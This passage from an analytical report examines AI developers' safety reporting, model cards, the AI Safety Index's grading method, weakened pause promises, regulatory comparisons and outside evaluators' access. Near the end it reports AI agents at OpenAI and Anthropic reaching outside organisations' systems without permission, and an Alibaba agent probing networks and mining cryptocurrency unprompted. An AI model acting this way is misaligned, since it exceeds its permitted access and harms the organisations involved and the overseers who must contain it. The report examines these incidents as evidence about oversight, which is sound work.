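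OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, relying on its narrower reading of the framework's wording. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. The allegation remains unproven, but the critics took their evidence from the card and would not have had it if OpenAI had released the model without one.

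Critics of Anthropic, the highest-ranked developer, have focused on the content of its system cards. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data and reported declines in the models' safety results under a reassuring headline. The analysts found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so readers who compare the two companies could miss them.

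### How the explanations change what counts as normal

Each company's explanation, if accepted, narrows the set of releases that need a prompt report:

| Release | Report | Company's explanation | Part played by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | After 23 days | More testing before wider release | None documented |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | After 22 days, with danger tests added later | Still experimental | Inferred by critics |
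| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None planned | Not a frontier model | Documented in the rule OpenAI cited |
| Deep Think update, February 2026 | Card for a newer model after 7 days | Runs on a model already tested | None documented |

If an experimental release needs no report, the company controls the deadline, because it decides when the experiment ends. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students while still calling it a preview. The preview label is a poor guide to how many people can use or misuse a model. The lawmakers' proposed definition of deployment would close this gap.

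Only OpenAI's explanation, for GPT-4.1, is documented as involving a comparison with rivals. When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI cited the 2023 wording on models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". Under that rule, a model needs no report if any company already has a more powerful one. As the best models improve, companies can release increasingly capable models below them without reporting on any. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had published a safety evaluation that identified some risks.

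OpenAI also cited its *Preparedness Framework*, which calls for a new safeguards report when a release could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing reports don't cover. This is a better reason for not publishing a system card, because it depends on how dangerous the model is, not on how it ranks against other models. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.1 met that condition, because OpenAI didn't publish the test results.

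Google's explanation for Deep Think relied on a comparison with its earlier model. This reasoning is sound for a small update, since repeating every test after every change would waste effort. It is much weaker when performance on a difficult benchmark more than doubles. A company that reasons this way over several updates could end up relying on tests of a far less capable model.

No company was reported as defending itself by saying that its rivals published no more. Critics suggested that competition played a part. Bankston described "a race to the bottom", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that the pressure to be fastest and best had grown. Commercial pressure is a plausible cause, but their comments aren't evidence of what Google's managers were thinking. Meta's card for Llama 4 that April was about as brief as Google's, so readers who compared only those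 two might have thought six pages was normal.

Google's omission was harder to excuse because, as Transformer pointed out, Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published cards for comparable releases. A comparison with Chinese developers would have given a very different impression. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results published by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested other models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, and cards for a few flagship models can't fairly be compared with a count of every release.

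### How well companies keep voluntary promises

The most systematic evidence comes from a study that Wang and colleagues presented at the 2025 AI, Ethics, and Society conference. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

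The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed about a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%. No company had public evidence that it met all 30 indicators. Even OpenAI lacked public evidence that it described its model's limitations and appropriate uses, two of the seven indicators on public reporting. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model.

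Companies did worst at showing how they protect model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right because the other five companies each scored at most 66.7%, so the average could not exceed 20.8% (5 × 66.7 / 16).

A zero means Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. The scores can also be too generous. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they didn't make models that produce them. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the same company did something that worked against it.

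An earlier check had a similar result. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after one year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on adversarial testing and watermarks, but less on public reporting and information sharing.

Each study describes a single point in time, so neither can show whether compliance was rising or falling. Wang and colleagues also scored each company on one flagship model, using only information available by 31 December 2024. Google ranked third, but less than three months after that date it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, so its ranking was a poor guide to whether it would report promptly on its next major model.

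### Reports of shorter testing

A late safety report would matter less if outsiders knew the company had tested the model for long enough. In April 2025 CyberScoop mentioned reports that OpenAI was cutting the time it spent testing new models for safety and security. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said companies seemed to be "cutting more and more corners". CyberScoop gave no figures, so this is weak evidence of how much testing had shrunk.

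Wired reported in March 2025 that Google had rushed product testing and that several reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns. According to Transformer, Wired also reported that Google's trust and safety teams had added new roles after the complaints. Product reviews cover more than catastrophic risks, so the report doesn't show that Google shortened its tests for dangerous capabilities.

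Time is also an imperfect measure, because automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks. A company could answer the criticism by publishing the dates its testers received the model, the version they tested and the release date.

### Evidence of better reporting

Other evidence points to improvement. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts, according to The AI Downside. That averages about 12 hours per expert, so the total reflects many short contributions more than long investigations. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported that Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos in April 2026. By comparison, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages.

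A longer model card gives outsiders more to check, but it doesn't necessarily make developers easier to compare. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) says that most frontier models now come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and reports, but that laboratories often test different things or run the same test with different tools and settings. Someone who wants to know whether a company's models have become safer has to check that it still runs the same tests. Google warned in its updated Gemini 2.5 Pro card that the new safety results were not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards because it had improved its evaluations.

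The companies' records are uneven compared with their own earlier conduct. Google published a card for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was late with the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card. OpenAI had published reports for earlier fine-tuned models, published none for GPT-4.1, and released GPT-5.3-Codex with a card detailed enough for critics to use against the company. Reporting seems to have declined in early 2025 and then partly recovered for the companies' main models, but it appears less reliable for special modes and more powerful versions. However, these are cases that critics or journalists happened to notice. Measuring the trend would require counting every major release by the American developers and how many had a card on the first day, as SemiAnalysis did for the Chinese ones.

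## What public scorecards of AI developers show and miss

Several organisations rate each company using safety frameworks, system cards and test results. A scorecard with a fixed scale can show every company declining at once, which a ranking can't. The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index, now in its fourth edition, uses such a scale. Most companies' scores fell between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose in the same period, even though the company had weakened its promise to pause.

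### How the AI Safety Index is made

The institute's staff first choose indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities or protects whistleblowers. The summer 2026 edition had 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). The staff then gather evidence on each company from its own documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not.

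A panel of outside experts, who according to the Future of Life Institute's summary are volunteers, reads the evidence and gives each company a letter grade in each domain. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them twice. If g_rk is the grade that reviewer r gives a company in domain k, and n_k is the number of reviewers who graded that domain, then:

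domain score: D_k = (1/n_k) × Σ_r g_rk

overall score: S = (1/6) × (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_6)

Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten, and a good grade in one can offset a bad grade in another. In July 2026 Anthropic had a B+ for Information Sharing and a D+ for Existential Safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Sharing information is useful, but it doesn't replace a way to control such systems. If the institute had used each company's lowest domain grade as its overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have tied at D+, and Google DeepMind would have had a D.

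One reviewer criticised companies for promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The Existential Safety grades support this criticism, since the three leaders are within a third of a letter grade of each other and the other six companies all have an F.

Experts can weight the indicators as they choose, which lets them focus on what they think matters most but makes changes in the grades hard to explain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a domain grade changed because companies behaved differently or because reviewers gave more weight to another indicator.

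The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, which also hide small differences and exaggerate others. The institute appears to round down, so a C+ covers every score from 2.3 up to just below 2.7. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28, but its grade in the results table dropped from C+ to C, though the report's text still gives it a C+. Anthropic, at 2.66, could have lost 0.36 points and kept its grade.

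### Whether the grades behave like an absolute standard

The Future of Life Institute's index began in late 2024 with six companies and seven reviewers. The third edition, published in December 2025, covered eight companies, and its top three had also led the previous edition. The table compares the third edition with the one from July 2026. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

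| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Average of all companies | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the eight companies in both editions | 1.56 | 1.39 |

Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions lost points, and only Meta gained. This is good evidence that the panel wasn't simply ranking the companies or grading on a curve, since either method would have kept the average roughly constant. Even the top company got no higher than a C+ overall.

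The decline was very uneven, however. The three leaders lost between 0.01 and 0.07 points, while xAI lost 0.52 and DeepSeek 0.55. The leaders' losses are small enough that a small change in the panel could explain them. Two reviewers left after the winter edition and one joined. In a domain graded by seven people, replacing one reviewer with someone who grades a full letter higher raises the domain score by 0.14.

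The new edition also added Mistral, which came last with 0.33. Adding it lowered the overall average by about 0.12 points, and the other eight companies' lower scores reduced it by about another 0.16. Anthropic's own score fell slightly, but its lead over the average grew from 1.11 points in December to 1.39 in July because other companies did worse and a weak newcomer joined. Alder's lead grew in the same way in the invented example.

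The institute gives reviewers a written description of each grade that doesn't refer to other companies. A framework earns a B in the Safety Frameworks domain if it is "robust", covers the main risks and has defined thresholds and oversight, with only minor gaps. It earns a C if it is "basic" and lacks clear thresholds or details of governance. But reviewers still have to decide what counts as robust, and may do so by comparing a framework with the best one now available.

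The descriptions for this domain also concern how complete and clear a company's framework is, rather than how much protection the company promises. None mentions whether a company would stop developing a model it couldn't make safe. A company could therefore improve its grade by describing weaker commitments in more detail. The scale for Current Harms comes closer to measuring protection because it rates how well a company controls serious harms, but much of the evidence for that domain comes from safety benchmarks. One reviewer said that passing them showed only "basic functionality".

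The institute also shows reviewers the relevant parts of the European Union's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. These could serve as a fixed reference point, but the institute presents them only as background and lets reviewers apply their own standards.

### What happened to the grades when companies weakened their pause promises

The summer 2026 edition traces how each of the four companies changed its promise. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would" pause development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second version, it wrote that its response "may" include a pause, and the institute found no such commitment in versions 3.0 and 3.1. METR read the framework more generously in its 2025 survey and still counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting.

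In April 2026, Meta changed its framework's instruction for models at the critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its instruction for the next level down from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI once promised to deploy only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Since April 2025, it has promised to halt development of a model at its highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its framework has also included the marginal risk clause.

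The two domains most relevant to these promises are Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety:

| Developer | When it weakened the promise | Safety Frameworks, winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Existential Safety, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | C+ to B- | D to D+ |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | C+ to C+ | D to D+ |
| Google DeepMind | By September 2025 | C+ to C | D to D |
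| Meta | April 2026 | D+ to C- | F to F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened their pause promises when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the winter edition on 8 November 2025. But weakened pause promises did not become a key finding until the July 2026 edition, after Anthropic and Meta had weakened theirs too. Of the four developers, only Anthropic and Meta changed their promises between the two editions, and both received higher grades for their frameworks in the second.

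There are at least three possible explanations for Anthropic's steady overall score and higher framework grade.

Anthropic may have made real gains that offset the loss. Its grades rose in four domains and fell in two, Risk Assessment (from B to C+) and Information Sharing (from A- to B+). In December 2025 it had only promised to publish its whistleblowing policy. It had done so by the summer, which probably helped raise its Governance grade from B- to B. In the Safety Frameworks domain, reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and thresholds, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its procedures and risk reports. GovAI also found that version 3 of the policy expanded Anthropic's reporting, so a panel that valued oversight more than the pause could reasonably have raised the grade.

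Averaging may also have diluted the loss, because losing one promise, however important, can have only a small effect on an average of six domains. If every reviewer had lowered Anthropic's grades in both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety by a full letter because of the pause, its overall score would have fallen by 2/6, or 0.33 points, to 2.33, which is still a C+. If only one of five reviewers had done this in one domain, the overall score would have fallen by 0.03.

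Finally, the reviewers' expectations may have moved. If every leading company has weakened its promise, a reviewer may start to regard a weak promise as normal and give a B- to a framework that would have earned a C+ a year earlier. The reviewers' comments are evidence against this. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel as a whole wanted a unilateral promise to pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, also a reviewer, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies had backed away from commitments to release systems only with appropriate safety measures. But a reviewer can notice a decline and still grade Anthropic's framework by comparing it with OpenAI's.

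Reviewers' expectations could also have risen. Models became much more capable between the two editions, and reviewers who demanded stronger safeguards in response would have given lower grades for the same conduct. In that case, a developer whose grade stayed the same would have improved somewhat.

Offsetting gains and dilution are enough to explain why the overall score hardly changed, but they don't rule out lower expectations as a cause of the higher framework grade. The institute could test this by including last year's evidence in next year's grading, with names and dates removed, and checking whether reviewers give it the same grades. Reviewers might recognise the companies anyway, but a large difference would still suggest that grading standards had changed.

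### The end of the bans on military use

An index can also miss a common change because it has no indicator for it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. The dates are clearest for three of them:

- OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, though it kept a separate rule against developing or using weapons.
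- Meta kept its general ban but made an exception in November 2024 for US government agencies, defence contractors and four close allies.
- Google dropped a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance, in February 2025.

The institute's timeline for Anthropic begins in November 2024, with a partnership to supply US defence and intelligence agencies, and doesn't record when an earlier ban ended. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

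All of this happened before the institute finished collecting evidence for the winter 2025 edition, which had no indicator for military use. The institute added one in July 2026, 30 months after OpenAI's change and 17 months after Google's. Comparing the leading companies with one another would not have revealed the change either, but comparing their usage policies with those from 2023 would have revealed it immediately.

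The new indicator's effect on the grades is hard to see. Reviewers explicitly took military use into account only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Iran that killed many civilians. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that its model was involved, and the US military is investigating. Anthropic's grade for Current Harms still rose from C+ to B-. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said decisions about how customers deploy its models "are not our business", but the reviewers' reported comments on Mistral in this domain are about its benchmark results.

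People disagree about whether ending the bans made anyone less safe. In the blog post announcing its change, which the head of Google DeepMind co-wrote, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and use it to support national security. Meta also argues that the United States and its allies need the best tools to defend themselves. On this view, a company that refuses to work with democratic governments gives their adversaries an advantage. The institute argues that AI failures in military use can kill people rather than just cause commercial harm, and that defence contracts give companies a reason to put speed before safety. In April 2026, about 600 Google employees urged the company not to deepen its work with the Pentagon.

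The bans were commitments, and the companies clearly weakened them. The effect on protection depends on what the military does with the models and what limits remain. Anthropic kept two limits, which bar mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026, two days after loosening its promise to pause, it refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing "any lawful use", and the Pentagon then formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. A single grade for Anthropic would have had to combine a commitment it had weakened with one it had kept despite serious consequences.

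### Other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It checks whether a company has stated how much risk it will accept and translated that into key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model is becoming, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. A good framework links the two with an "if-then" rule. As a hypothetical example, if a model helps beginners complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, then the company's filters must block at least 99% of requests for such help.

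Of these scorecards, SaferAI's comes closest to measuring the protection gap, because it compares a company's safeguards with the danger instead of with other companies' safeguards. But SaferAI rates what companies have written, so a high rating is evidence only about their commitments. Few frameworks contain numbers that would make a rule tying safeguards to the danger easy to check. The Future of Life Institute says this weakness has persisted since earlier editions of its index.

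The two ratings are also not fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and some evidence that SaferAI collected, although its own panel decides the grades. If both rank the same company first, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had gathered their evidence separately.

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading companies do to prevent catastrophic risks. The institute used the project's record of companies' safety research, but had to add later papers and companies that the project didn't cover. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, before Anthropic and Meta loosened their pause promises. Someone who relied on it in 2026 could have used it as a baseline for measuring the industry's decline, but would have needed other sources to learn what had changed.

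The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a narrower subject, how much companies disclose about their models. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published editions in October 2023 and May 2024.

The average score on any such index can change because of new indicators or new companies as well as changes in conduct. Suppose an index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and its publisher replaces 30 that companies meet 90% of the time with harder ones that they meet 30% of the time. The average falls by 30 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 18 points, although no company has changed its conduct. Readers can separate the effects by calculating the change on only the indicators and companies that appear in both editions. They can't do this fully for the AI Safety Index, because reviewers grade whole domains and the institute doesn't publish scores for single indicators. Its Current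 Harms domain went from seven indicators to nine in 2026, so even the leaders' steady scores don't measure exactly the same thing in both editions.

### What happened after the July 2026 grades

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had reached outside organisations' computer systems without permission during tests or training. Some of Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July. The reviewers could not have considered them, because the index depends largely on what companies and journalists have made public.

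A high rank did not guarantee that a company could contain its own agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two highest-ranked companies. The institute had also placed OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, partly for its broad range of tests, but OpenAI's chief scientist later admitted that the company had underestimated the model behind the most serious incident.

However, the incidents don't show that the ranking was wrong. The leading companies have some of the most capable models, which are better at breaking into other systems, and these companies may be more likely to detect and disclose what their agents do. A lower-ranked company could have had similar incidents without noticing or reporting them. The index had already recorded one at Alibaba, which ranked sixth. During training, an Alibaba agent began probing internal networks and mining cryptocurrency on the company's processors without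 being instructed to. A firewall alerted the company, and its researchers described the incident in a paper.

The panel's written findings were a better warning than the ranking. The report said that companies were not looking closely enough at the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before such use. The low grades for Existential Safety, which covers internal monitoring and control, also fit what happened. This is only modest evidence that the grades are accurate, because a panel that gives every company a low grade will look right after almost any accident.

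Reviewers for the next edition may have difficulty grading these events fairly. One of the two indicators added in 2026 covers publicly reported safety incidents and how companies respond to them. If reviewers mark OpenAI and Anthropic down for the number of incidents, a company that had just as many but kept them secret will rise relative to both companies.

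## When comparison raises standards and when it lowers them

Regulators of medical devices, air pollution, household appliances and railways have built comparison into their rules, some of which have let standards slip and others of which have raised them. The result depends largely on whether a rule compares newcomers with the best existing performer or a poor one, whether that reference can get worse, who does the measuring, and whether companies can all reduce their efforts together.

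### Medical devices that resemble older devices

Most medical devices that need US approval before sale reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The Supreme Court remarked in 1996 that this process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". When Congress set up the system in 1976, it let existing devices stay on the market, although many had never been reviewed for safety. They became predicates for new devices, which became predicates in turn.

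*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain of predicates back from the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, through 95 devices and more than fifty years. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. The manufacturer, DePuy, did not have to test the ASR XL in patients before selling it. It recalled the implant in 2010, after British registry data showed that surgeons had replaced about 13% of ASR XLs within five years.

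Kadakia and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern across many products in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*. They studied 156 devices that came through the 510(k) route and had a class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with its own class I recall. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as similar devices without a recall to have used such a predicate. Everhart and colleagues also linked recalled predicates to later recalls in a study of more than 35,000 devices, published in the same journal that month.

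These studies don't prove that the later devices inherited their faults. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, so both the old and new versions may fail for reasons unrelated to the comparison. But the law does little to stop manufacturers from reusing a bad predicate. A predicate becomes ineligible if the FDA removes it from the market or a court rules against it, but a device that its maker withdrew voluntarily can still be used as one. The manufacturer also chooses the predicate, so the new device needs to match only the weakest one that the FDA will accept. Once the FDA clears the new device, competitors can cite it as a predicate too.

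### Rules that start from the best performers

Since 1990, the US Clean Air Act has used comparison to raise standards. For industrial sources of toxic pollutants such as mercury and benzene, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set limits at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of existing sources. In an industry with 50 plants, these are the six cleanest. If there are fewer than 30 plants, the agency uses the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can't consider cost when setting these minimums, but it can when deciding whether to require stricter limits.

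Congress turned to comparison because regulation under an absolute standard had stalled. The earlier law required the EPA to set limits according to each pollutant's danger to health, and in twenty years it did so for only seven pollutants. Under the 1990 law, the EPA first bases limits on what the cleanest plants already achieve, which is easier to determine. Eight years after setting a limit, the agency has to assess the remaining health risk and tighten the limit if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety.

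The EPA once tried to soften the minimum by basing it on what every plant with the right equipment could achieve. A federal court rejected this in 2001 because the law refers to what the best performers actually achieve. The EPA's best-performer limits for coal and oil power plants date from 2012, and the agency reports that mercury emissions from these plants fell 86% between 2010 and 2017. The limits don't explain the whole drop, since some coal plants closed because gas was cheaper.

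Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, applies a similar idea to cars and appliances. Officials find the most efficient product on sale in each category, excluding unusual or very expensive ones, and use its efficiency, adjusted for expected technical progress, as a target for some years ahead. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across its sales, so it can still sell a few inefficient models. According to Japan's economy ministry, air conditioners became 67.8% more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the 66.1% it had expected. Refrigerators improved by 55.2% between 1998 and 2004, compared with the 30.5% it had expected.

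The refrigerator figure is less impressive than it looks. Japan changed its official test in 2006 because refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than the old test measured. Beating a target so easily can also mean the target was too low.

Both programmes could tempt the leader to hold back, since the best product on the market later becomes the minimum standard for everyone. Theory predicts this for the best-practice rule in Dijkstra and colleagues' experiment on yardstick competition. Japanese manufacturers had another reason to improve, because an efficient air conditioner saves its buyer money. The buyer of an AI model gets no such direct benefit from a safeguard against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

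### The railway rule against getting worse

French railways have long followed the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. One part can be less safe if another makes up for it. European Union rules adopted in 2013 also let a railway company justify a significant change by comparing it with an existing system. But the existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. An independent body checks the company's assessment.

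The American device rules lack this approval condition. A fifty-year-old hip implant could remain in a chain of predicates after surgeons had abandoned it, whereas a railway company can't use an old signalling system as its reference if nobody would approve it now. The French principle by itself only prevents decline. European law separately requires governments to maintain railway safety and to improve it where reasonably practicable. Railway accidents in Europe have become rarer, but better technology and many other rules contributed, so it is hard to say how much the principle helped.

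| Rule | Reference | Can the reference get worse? | Who measures? | Can companies loosen together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device clearance | An older device that the manufacturer picks | Yes, through a chain of devices | Manufacturer, with FDA review | Yes, by citing one another's devices |
| US toxic air limits | Best 12% of existing plants | Not unless the EPA rewrites the limit | EPA, from plants' emissions data | Only before the EPA sets the limit |
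| Top Runner | Most efficient product on sale | Not before the target date | Manufacturers, using an official test | They could hold back before the next target |
| European rail | A system that would still win approval | Only if approval standards fall | Company, with an independent check | Not without the regulator |

AI companies' clauses that permit weaker safeguards resemble the device rules, because they use a careless rival as the reference and each company judges the rival for itself. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's significantly better safeguard, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, is closer to Top Runner because it can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough and the cost is similar, and it does not appear to have publicly named a safeguard it adopted for this reason.

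### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can raise standards across its industry without any regulator. He writes that rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, that its risk reports help the public oversee the industry, and that responsible practices attract good staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a certain practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He reports similar effects with customers and the media.

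This is a plausible account of how a rival's attention shifts, but it rests on the word of Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion and doesn't name the practices or the companies here. The writer Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly likes the mechanism but sees how it could mislead. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise the practice to fit in, and the rival then overestimates how much recruits care about it.

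Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite the company's mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race both to adopt safer practices and to build superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate".

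METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's researchers thought that help from AI itself explained much of the increase. Safeguards would also have to improve faster to keep up.

The best-known evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and about a dozen companies had one by late 2025. Anthropic's example probably helped, since later companies had a text to copy. But METR had helped to originate the idea, and governments set a deadline through the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can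 Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other major developers had released theirs ahead of that summit.

A rival can also put pressure on the leader. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic for not having good enough tests to rule out that its models could automate AI research. Rivals have the expertise to make such criticisms and a commercial reason to look for faults.

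### How Anthropic and OpenAI carried out their evaluator pledges

The clearest case of one company's promise prompting another's came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the access a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

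Outside evaluators had already worked with these companies. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The September pledges offered more, because evaluators would work inside the companies and follow development as it happened.

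Anthropic started to carry out its pledge 33 days later. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

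Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, though Anthropic has said it may later widen those rights. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and already ran a joint business group with the firm, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Unlike a plant under the pollution rules, Anthropic also chooses who evaluates it.

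METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much an outside check can add. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, since it found the report's own evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

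On 5 November METR published two further assessments, based on a project that began before the September pledge and was separate from it. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public risk report understated how fast development was speeding up. Outsiders who had only Anthropic's report would have missed this.

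The public couldn't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern about this subject, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement as long as METR stays independent.

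OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, and the assessors themselves have been open about the limits:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour such as deception. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
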